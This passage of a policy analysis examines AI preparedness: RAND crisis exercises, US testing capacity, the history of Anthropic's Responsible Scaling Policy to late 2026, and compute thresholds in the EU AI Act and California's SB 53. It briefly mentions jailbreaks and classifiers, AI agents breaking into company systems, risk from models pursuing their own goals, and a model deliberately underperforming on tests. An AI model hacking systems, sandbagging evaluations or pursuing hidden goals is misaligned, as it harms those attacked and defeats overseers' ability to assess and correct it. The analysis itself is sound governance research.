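The biggest difference from Davis's method is that CFG does not set a budget, price the options or say which to drop if money runs short. It warns governments against picking individual measures, because they depend on one another and adopting only some may not bring partial success. If so, a plan meant to be robust relies on the vulnerable assumption that EU institutions and many national governments will carry out nearly all of it, including three options that CFG itself considers politically difficult.

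### A crisis meeting at RAND

RAND has instead put people in an imaginary crisis to see what they find they need. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots, in which participants play the American president's senior national security advisers. They first learn from intelligence reports that China's leaders have decided to spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) within twelve months. Then a leading American company says it has already crossed a threshold that it considers AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

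The participants had to decide whether to believe the Chinese timetable and the company's claim. They also wanted a quick way to tell whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who expected a lasting advantage were more willing to recommend aggressive action, some of which would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures. People who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hold back Chinese work. Others who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

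A technical judgement that nobody in the room could check was therefore influencing decisions about relations between two nuclear powers. According to Girven, a RAND researcher, the six groups needed credible technical checks, established ways of working with AI companies, rapid threat analysis, and the ability to act quickly. Time was especially short. If clearances took as long as CFG says they do, some outside experts would still have been waiting for theirs when the twelve months ran out, even if officials had started recruiting on the day they heard about China's programme.

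These findings partly reflect the design of the exercise, because a scenario in which a company makes a dramatic claim will naturally make people want to check it. The discussions also show what participants thought they lacked, which may differ from what would have helped. RAND can test the scenario's influence by using other crises, and by October 2025 it had run 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios. Two more reports titled *Infinite Potential* cover some of these sessions. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four runs of Robot Insurgency, and Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) on ten runs, with 119 participants, of a scenario in which an AI-generated virus escapes and causes a pandemic. A need that shows up in all nine scenarios would be a much better guide to spending than one that shows up only in Two Moonshots.

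### What the US government has built

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers, lists the government's needs in more detail. Published in November 2025 by the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, it argues that the federal government must be able to notice dangers, change policy quickly and respond to incidents.

| Ability | Main proposals | Problem at the time |
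|---|---|---|
| Noticing dangers | $59.2 million a year for the government's AI testing centre; protection for whistleblowers; a plan for compulsory testing | The centre received only $10–20 million in fiscal 2025, and companies shared information voluntarily |
| Changing policy quickly | "Playbooks" listing the legal powers available in each kind of emergency; a permanent group drawn from several agencies | A new federal rule can take two to three years |
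| Responding to incidents | Regular exercises with AI companies; a full-time review board that can demand evidence | An earlier board for cyberattacks finished only three investigations and could not compel companies to cooperate |

The testing centre is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would spend $34.2 million, most of its proposed budget, on 100 staff, including ten specialists in cyber-security and ten in biology. The whole budget is about 0.05% of what American private investors put into AI in 2024. Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* proposes a larger budget of at least $84 million a year.

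The playbooks may be the most useful idea on the list, because officials would have to check their legal powers before they need them. Egan and colleagues give the example of the Defense Production Act, which lets a president demand information from companies. The Act largely lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress had not renewed it a month later. A crisis plan that relied on it would have failed that autumn.

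Since then, the government's most visible progress has been in testing. An executive order in June 2026 set up classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. It asks developers whose models cross a secret threshold to give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing them to selected "trusted partners". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the threshold and decides which models cross it, so no outsider can catch mistakes.

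The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). It had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Other steps were smaller. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, announced a platform that will grade models on exclusive data (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). In October, Scale AI released a test to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). A House committee approved a bill that would give CAISI a basis in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure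 advanced by House Science*, 2026). Even if the bill becomes law, Congress has to provide the money separately.

Nearly all of this helps the government measure threat capabilities. Officials with a month's access to a new model may learn that it can hack into power stations, but that access doesn't give them the legal power to stop the release or a team to protect the stations. If a new rule takes at least two years to make, officials with 30 days' notice can use only the powers and people they already have.

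Britain began building its testing capability earlier. According to CFG, its AI Security Institute recruited former OpenAI and DeepMind staff within months. Egan and colleagues put the institute's budget for fiscal 2026 at $88 million. There is some evidence that such bodies do useful work. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that the British and American centres had helped them find weaknesses in their models' safeguards.

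### Could a computer test more futures?

The ten endings cover only a small fraction of the cases that CFG's own questions could produce. The 512 combinations leave out timing, which has caused many of the surprises in AI. If each of the nine developments could happen in any of the next five years or not at all, there would be 6⁹ possible cases, or about 10 million. Exploratory modelling, the approach behind Davis's 32 versions of a war in the Persian Gulf, would let a computer search these cases for the conditions in which a policy fails.

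A small example, using the AI Futures Project's formula for the time until AI can fully automate coding, shows what this could add to AI policy. Suppose AI now makes coding 1.5, 2 or 4 times as fast, full automation requires a speed-up of 10, 20 or 40 times, and the gain over unaided speed doubles every three, five or eight months. These illustrative values give 27 cases, in which full automation is 5 to 50 months away. The next table shows in how many of them a government would finish a project before coding is fully automated.

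| Time the project takes | In time if it starts now | In time if it starts in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 26 of 27 | 22 of 27 |
| 12 months | 22 of 27 | 15 of 27 |
| 24 months | 10 of 27 | 6 of 27 |
| 36 months | 3 of 27 | 2 of 27 |

If the government waits six months for better evidence, the one-year project finishes in time in seven fewer cases, the largest drop for any project in the table. The three-year project is usually too late whatever the government does, so officials should look for a faster version of it. Officials would not have learned either point from one story about 2027 and another about 2040. The counts are not probabilities, because the 27 cases are not equally likely and a different choice of values would change the counts.

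This model is simple because it covers only time. A model that could compare CFG's twenty options would also need equations for how governments react to an accident, or how much safety work companies abandon when a rival catches up. Nobody has measured these things well. Davis's war models at least used quantities that soldiers can observe, such as the distance an army covers in a day. An error in one equation would affect all 10 million cases and mislead every government that used the model, and the size of the exercise may make people trust the result too much.

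Stories are easier for ministers to read and argue about, which is why CFG wanted no more than about ten. Many of the combinations it left out would lead to the same decision anyway. But CFG merged combinations whose stories seemed alike, and two futures with similar stories can affect a particular policy very differently. A rough model could search for cases where an option fails, and writers could turn the worst of them into stories for officials to discuss.

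### Are robust options too weak?

An option that is acceptable in every future may do too little in the most dangerous one. CFG's selection method makes this likely because it deliberately favoured robust and politically feasible options over those that suited only one future or would meet strong opposition. A legal power to halt AI training in an emergency would probably fail both tests, although it might be a government's most valuable tool in Takeoff.

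Some of CFG's own ratings support the objection. CFG says that in Takeoff, the EU's code of practice for AI developers may need stricter measures alongside it, and events would move too fast for diplomacy with countries such as Japan and Canada. It also calls its plan to make European industry indispensable to AI companies "less relevant" in that scenario.

Ratings in words also don't show how large the benefits and harms are. Suppose, with invented figures, that better training for officials prevents 1 unit of harm in every future. An emergency power to halt AI training prevents 100 units in Takeoff but causes 1 unit in any other future, perhaps because officials use it after a false alarm. If p is the probability of Takeoff, the emergency power prevents 100p − (1 − p), or 101p − 1, units of harm on average. This is more than training officials prevents whenever p is above about 2%. CFG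 chose not to give probabilities, but with these figures a government would only have to judge whether p is above that threshold.

One reply is that a government can't use strong measures well without the ordinary ones. The officials in Two Moonshots could have ordered drastic action, but they had no way to tell whether the company's claim was true. An emergency power is much more dangerous when the people who hold it can't recognise a false alarm. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), makes a similar argument. They want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AGI takes and on keeping its later options open. But they say their strategy does not try to restrict the pace of AI progress, so it offers little to anyone who believes that the pace is itself the danger.

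A better reply is that expert staff, secure communications with AI companies and technology for verifying a treaty are cheap compared with the harm they might prevent, but take time to put in place however much a government spends. A government that starts early loses little in Plateau and reduces the risk of having nothing ready in Takeoff. This argument covers only part of CFG's list. Unified capital markets and energy independence are also slow to achieve, but they are expensive, and the case for them rests mostly on Europe's economy.

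The reply also lets governments prepare both modest and drastic measures. They can pay now for cheap preparations that take a long time, and draft the drastic measures for later use, as the playbooks proposed by Egan and colleagues would allow. Drafting an order to halt AI training costs almost nothing, even if progress slows and nobody ever signs it. Passing the law that would make the order valid is much harder, and a legislature may refuse until the danger is obvious.

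## Anthropic's capability thresholds, 2023 to 2026

Capability thresholds are another way for AI companies to prepare for a danger without knowing when it will arrive. Anthropic published the first company policy based on them, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. In the largest revision, Anthropic dropped its best-known promise, which was to pause if its safeguards weren't ready.

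### The rule of 2023

Anthropic set a threshold and a matching set of safeguards for each ability that worried it, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If tests suggested that a model had crossed the threshold, the company had to apply the safeguards, or pause development and release if it couldn't. Anthropic calls these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In a review of the policy's first years, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to choose safeguards for models several generations away.

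A rule like this needs no date, so someone who expected AI to help with biological weapons in 2025 and someone who expected it in 2040 could both accept it. If the later forecast was right, the company would have spent little in the meantime. The company also wouldn't have to reschedule its safeguards each time a group like the AI Futures Project changed its forecast.

The rule still depends on enough warning, because safeguards take months to build. The 2023 policy therefore called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better methods, so that tests would give warning while models were still well short of the threshold. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the buffer lasts log 6 / log g years. Anthropic has used ninefold growth as an example of normal progress, which gives about ten months. If progress is twice as fast, the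 yearly factor is 9 × 9 = 81 and the buffer lasts about five months. Safeguards that took fifteen months to build would be about five months late in the first case and ten months late in the second.

The promise to pause covered that gap. In assumption-based planning, the tests would be called signposts and the pause a hedging action. It protected the public even if Anthropic had misjudged how fast its models would improve or how long the safeguards would take.

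The promise always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, traces how it grew. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to regulate the danger.

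The buffer lasted less than a year. In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses found in 2024. One round of tests finished three days late, which hardly matters. Some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do. In one subject, Anthropic hadn't designed the tests to establish the buffer, and it admitted that its methods could not predict a buffer with confidence. It judged that the lapses had created minimal risk. In the new version of the policy, Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure and allowed six months between full rounds of tests instead of three.

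### The ASL-3 safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed a low risk of helping people make chemical or biological weapons. The main concern was people with modest resources and a basic technical education, such as a science degree. Anthropic hadn't shown that a model could give them dangerous help, but a cautious if-then rule requires a developer to act when it can't rule this out.

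The most important safeguard is a set of classifiers, AI programs that read users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic also reviews conversations afterwards, vets customers who need exemptions, and pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, or ways of tricking a model into giving forbidden answers. Other measures make it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.

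Anthropic relaxed the security standard in the same month. Previously, the only insiders the company didn't have to guard against were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 extended the exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that large numbers of people were more likely to get dangerous help through a jailbreak than through a stolen model, and that few employees could carry out such a theft. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it just as it had to meet the standard, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the new analysis of the danger was better or just convenient.

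The strongest evidence that the policy changed Anthropic's behavior is its work against jailbreaks. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea for such policies in 2023 and later led the writing of version 3.0, believes the company would not otherwise have become so resistant to them. The classifiers used to block jailbreaks affect the product's speed and cost, irritate some customers, and need work from departments with other priorities. A public requirement gave those departments a shared goal. Karnofsky is less sure that the goal deserved so much effort. He also thinks the focus on stolen weights may have drawn attention away from duller security work that would have protected the company against more kinds of attack.

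Later events suggest that Anthropic kept up the effort. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reported in September that the company had blocked multiple accounts, so it caught some suspicious users, though nobody knows how many it missed. In October Anthropic finished building an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its reward programme combined, a goal it had set for January 2027. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a comparison of the system with bounties that ran from April to September.

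The policy also influenced other companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies in all that followed Anthropic. Some of them also built classifiers against biological weapons.

None of this shows what Anthropic would have done without thresholds. Karnofsky's testimony is useful because he saw the work from inside, but he also helped invent the policy. His account is more convincing because he criticises so much of the rest of the policy.

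### The grey zone

After activating ASL-3, Anthropic wanted to know whether its models could really help a novice make a weapon. By February 2026 the models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly and easily, but passing them doesn't settle the question, because laboratory work also takes practical skill. Anthropic therefore supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory, which Karnofsky described as a randomised controlled trial. Such trials usually assign people at random to work with or without AI and compare their results.

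Anthropic called the results ambiguous and said that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. If AI starts to improve twice as fast, a nine-month trial will fall as far behind as an eighteen-month trial did before.

Karnofsky calls this problem the "grey zone", where a company can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose Anthropic would call the risk low if there were less than a 1% chance that a model could guide a novice through every step of making a weapon, while governments and rival companies would act only if the chance were above 50%. If the best evidence puts the chance between 5% and 30%, Anthropic must apply its safeguards but can't persuade anyone else to do the same. The real gap may be larger, since Anthropic was still in the grey zone more than nine months after activating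 ASL-3.

A company can tolerate uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold if it can afford the safeguards on its own. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards at a reasonable cost and could keep them in place while the evidence stayed unclear. But it had also hoped that crossing a threshold would create agreement about the danger and lead governments to act. That requires evidence strong enough to convince people who would rather not believe it, and Anthropic concluded that the science of testing could not yet provide such evidence.

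### Pressure, and safeguards out of reach

The requirements for the next thresholds were much harder to meet. Karnofsky thought the old policy implied that Anthropic would have to protect its model weights, and perhaps its classifiers, against government-backed attackers. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such defences in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cited a RAND study on protecting model weights, which found that the highest level of security was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

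This gave Anthropic a strong reason not to find that a model had crossed a threshold. Doing so could have required the company to stop while its rivals carried on, and the evidence would probably have been too weak to make them stop too. Karnofsky reports enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on schedule. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result.

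His account deserves some weight because a company gains little by admitting that its risk assessments were under pressure, though it also supports the change he wanted to make. Another possible remedy was to let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky considers outside review valuable but experimental, since few organisations have both the expertise and the independence.

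He also rejects the idea that Anthropic should have paused as a warning to the world. In his view, a company that stops without convincing evidence looks alarmist, and its competitors use the time to attract its investors and staff. He thinks a pause could be right in some future circumstances, but he didn't trust himself to define them in advance. The 2023 rule was based on the opposite assumption, that Anthropic would judge better before commercial pressure arrived.

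### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if safeguards can't keep risk acceptable | Delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| ASL-3 protection against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Kept, whatever competitors do |
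| Security against thieves backed by governments | Expected at higher thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | One threshold for replacing a junior researcher, another for a dramatic acceleration | One threshold, for doubling the pace of progress |
| Safety goals | Safeguards tied to thresholds | A public "roadmap" of goals that do not bind the company |
| Public assessment | Reports on abilities and safeguards | A "Risk Report" every three to six months, including some models used only inside the company |

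Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that meets the automated research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, and it must match their safety. Anthropic admits that it often won't know whether either situation applies. Companies reveal little about their unreleased models, so these promises may seldom take effect.

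A third promise is easier to use. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but the promise doesn't require Anthropic to delay anything.

Anthropic removed the lower research threshold just as it was finding it hard to say that its models were below it. This attracted less attention than the loss of the pause, but it shows how the problems combined. On 10 February, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace a junior researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it liked. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to write a case explaining how it had reduced the risk from models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. Opus 4.6 was not the cause, since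 Karnofsky had been arguing for a rewrite since February 2025, and Anthropic published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway.

### The dispute over the pause

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions. Someone might have taken a job at Anthropic, or decided that strict laws were less urgent, because the company had said it would stop if it had to. This objection holds even if the new policy is better, since those people can't go back and decide again.

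Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always had the right to revise the policy and that he had thought of the original as a first draft. But he accepts that the company gave people the impression it had bound itself, and he takes significant responsibility for the change. He says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had known how people would treat later revisions.

The policy's wording supports the critics. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by calling itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The exception for competitors appeared only in a footnote. Anthropic was entitled to change the policy, but people who had taken the opening statement at face value had reason to feel misled.

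Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They see three courses that Anthropic could have taken once safeguards fell behind:

- It could have kept the promise and paused, which the company believed would leave less careful developers in the lead.
- It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little to the danger.
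- It could drop the promise and explain why.

They prefer the third course because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also welcome the Risk Reports, since a model can be dangerous before its release, and point out that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard.

Williams and Freund still raise substantial concerns. Dropping the promise makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model whose risks are unacceptable, because a candid Risk Report won't cause the scandal that breaking a promise to pause would have. Other companies might copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. Anthropic also sets its own goals and judges whether it has met them. They think it could have promised more without waiting for anyone, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases its most capable models. If the real problem is that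 companies can't act alone, they argue, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

By their account, Anthropic started with strong safeguards under the old policy and could lower them if rivals were careless. Under the new one, it starts with weaker safeguards and raises them if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. Both policies allow the same behaviour when everyone knows that rivals are careless. But when nobody knows what rivals are doing, which is the usual situation, the old policy required the stronger safeguards and the new one doesn't.

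### A threshold that depends on a forecast

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company could still pause whenever it thought this was right. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews. Version 3.3 redefined the higher biological threshold as the ability to replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic later judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached this threshold.

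The threshold for automated research was harder to define. The February wording referred to a model that could fit two years of progress into one, which could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the pace of progress. These differ because doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double the pace of progress. Version 3.1 specified the pace of progress.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still the latest version in early November, sets two tests for a capability threshold, either of which is enough to cross it. The first is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly in large part because of AI, and further acceleration seems likely. The normal rate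 includes the fastest extended progress that Anthropic has seen without much help from AI.

The wording matters if other sources of progress weaken. Suppose that without AI the field would move at half its old speed, and that AI doubled that pace. Progress would return to its old speed, with AI responsible for half of it, but Anthropic would not have crossed the threshold. Anthropic defends this by saying that it wants to detect the start of a runaway process, and a steady trend is not one.

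Anthropic's August Risk Report estimated an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to a private version of the report, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private report's figures, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed. Nobody can measure the speed of research to within 1.5%, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 can't show whether the models crossed the threshold.

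In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's wider investigation that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report.

Zinner compares three versions of the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, which show its position changing over about two weeks. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. Investors may have learned of it first because a prospectus has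 to disclose serious risks.

The admission that Anthropic had missed an earlier acceleration is a problem for this kind of policy, because a threshold is useful only if the company notices reaching it. Allowing Anthropic to act on expectations partly solves this problem, but it removes the main advantage of the 2023 rule, which was that the company didn't have to forecast. Outsiders also can't check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

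Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to pause. Under version 3.4, it plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for threats, to pursue ambitious security research, to examine its models for dangerous tendencies, and to publish the findings with outside review. It also recommends that the industry make a strong argument for safety at this point, but this is not a binding commitment.

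Pressure on such decisions may not always favour the same answer. Under the old policy, crossing the threshold would have been very expensive, but investors could see AI that speeds up the company's research as good news. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that, the day before the shares began trading, Max Tegmark accused Anthropic of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that self-improving AI was its competitive advantage. Tegmark chairs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI.

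Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), described the company's recent steps as voluntary and proposed laws that would slow the whole industry. He still considers a halt to development infeasible and undesirable. The company can therefore keep building and using stronger models internally, where automated research takes place, so the pause in releases does more to protect the public from misuse than to slow that research.

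The decision counts against the fear that Anthropic would never hold back without a binding promise. But the company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses, and outsiders have no agreed standard for judging whether it did so too soon.

### The assumptions under the policy

Anthropic wrote its policy around thresholds, but the policy also depended on several assumptions about tests, safeguards and other people.

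| Assumption in 2023 | Result by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tests will show in time that a model is near a threshold | Failed. Biological tests and a trial left the answer unclear, and Anthropic noticed an acceleration in its research only afterwards |
| Safeguards will be ready when models need them | Held for ASL-3. Failed for defence against governments, which Anthropic decided it could not achieve alone |
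| Competitors will follow | Partly held. Many published similar policies, but Anthropic did not trust them to match the costliest safeguards |
| Governments will act as the danger grows | Mostly failed. Some required companies to publish safety frameworks, but federal action in the United States was slow |
| The company will judge its own models fairly | Uncertain. Karnofsky reports strong pressure but no unreasonable decisions |
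| The company will pause if it has to | Never tested, because Anthropic removed the promise first |

Most of the other assumptions depended on the first. Clear evidence of danger would have given competitors and governments a better reason to follow, and made commercial pressure less likely to affect the company's judgement. Several of these assumptions failed together, as Dewar's team had warned assumptions often do.

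In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it could not confidently predict how far its models were from a threshold, an early sign of trouble. It responded by dropping the required buffer, and the rewrite that tried to address the wider problem took another sixteen months. If Anthropic had treated reliable testing as an assumption that might fail, it could have prepared a hedge before the stakes rose. For example, it could have agreed to let an outside panel choose the safeguards for a model if it had been unable for six months to show that the model was below a threshold.

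## AI laws built on training compute and market release

Anthropic found it hard to prove whether its models had crossed a capability threshold. Lawmakers in the EU and California based their thresholds on training compute, which is easier to count. Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 sets it at 10²⁶.

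The AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers "general-purpose" models, which can do many kinds of tasks. It treats those above its training compute threshold as posing "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm across the EU. Developers of these models must test and secure them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. SB 53, signed in September 2025, calls a model above its own threshold a "frontier model". All developers of frontier models must report certain incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework.

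Neither legislature used RAND's assumption-based planning. The analysis below, which applies the method's five steps to the two laws, is original.

### Two assumptions under the laws

The laws depend on many assumptions, including that developers count their training operations honestly and that regulators have enough staff. The two that matter most here are that training compute tracks dangerous ability and that serious danger begins when a company puts a model on the market. Both are load-bearing, because if either failed, lawmakers would have to change what triggers the rules or when they start to apply. Events since 2025 show that both are also vulnerable.

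The compute threshold has a different legal role in the EU and California. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of July 2026, the EU test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities". A model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is presumed to have them, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. In California, the threshold is part of the definition, so the law does not cover a model below it, however dangerous the model is.

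SB 53 depends less on market release than the EU AI Act does. It expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, as *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out. The AI Act has no such explicit rule.

### How to estimate training compute

A common estimate for language models is

C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) that work on each token, and D is the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, in the training data. For each token, the computer uses every active parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations. That makes two plus four, or six, for each parameter and token.

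DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴.

DeepSeek-V3's training compute is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The model has 671 billion parameters but activates only a small share of them for each token. Someone who mistakenly used all 671 billion in the compute formula would get about 6 × 10²⁵ operations and conclude that the model was well above the EU threshold.

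The formula leaves out some compute, such as that used for handling very long texts and for any later training. Including it would not bring DeepSeek-V3 up to the threshold. The omission matters more for models close to the threshold and for models that use a lot of compute in later training.

### Ability without much more training compute

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it made by training V3's base model to reason through problems before answering. DeepSeek later reported that this took 147,000 hours of chip time, compared with 2.8 million for V3. If operations are roughly proportional to chip time, R1's training took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations in total, only 5% more than V3's. Yet R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on a difficult American mathematics contest, compared with 39.2% for V3.

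DeepSeek also tested distillation, which means training a smaller model on a stronger model's answers. It used a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The model scored 47% on the same contest when it was trained on its own attempts at reasoning, and 72.6% when it was instead trained on 800,000 examples prepared mostly with R1. The AI Act's preamble says developers should count the computation used to generate synthetic data, which would include writing those examples. It does not mention the far larger amount of computation used to train the model that wrote them.

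Computing power used to run a finished model does not count towards either threshold. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the original ARC-AGI test, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing power to answer. The adapter that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 needed no extra training.

Training methods have also become more efficient. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train in December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, would take only about 4.4 × 10²³ three years later. The estimate is rough, with a range of five to 14 months for the halving time. It is also based on how well models predict text, and nobody has a comparable figure for skill at hacking or biology.

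Compute is still relevant. Mathematics scores do not measure danger, and the companies with the strongest models still use enormous amounts of compute. But models trained with more compute are no longer reliably more capable. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5.

A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but very few above 10²⁶. These are minimum counts, because many companies no longer publish the figures needed to calculate training compute. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's 10²⁵ threshold by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶.

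No single training-compute threshold can spare ordinary models and still catch the efficient ones. Raising it would miss more of the efficient models, and lowering it would cover more of the ordinary ones.

### Why lawmakers still use it

The best argument for a compute threshold is that developers can calculate before training ends, and usually before it begins, whether a model will cross it. Companies have to reserve chips for a large training run months ahead. The AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Developers can't test for dangerous abilities until they have a model to test, and testing may be as slow as Anthropic's laboratory trial.

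Counting the operations used to train a model costs little, and the model can't lower the count by deliberately underperforming, as it might lower a test score. A compute threshold works best as a first filter. Suppose, with invented figures, that companies release 500 models a year, ten of them are dangerous, and a regulator can examine 40. If it picks at random, it will find 0.8 dangerous models on average. If eight of the dangerous models are among the 40 trained with the most compute, it will find eight by examining those 40 instead.

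The regulator still needs another way to find the other two. The EU's AI Act provides one, at least on paper, but California's law does not. The AI Act also lets a developer contest a wrong classification by arguing that its model, though above the compute threshold, is exceptional and poses no systemic risk.

### Keeping the compute line useful

A good signpost would be a model below the line that matches recent models above it on tests of dangerous ability. Regulators could decide in advance what score would count. For example, the Commission might promise to review the line whenever a model trained with less than 10²⁵ operations equals the previous year's best score on an agreed hacking test. The test would have to specify the software around the model and how much computing power the model may use.

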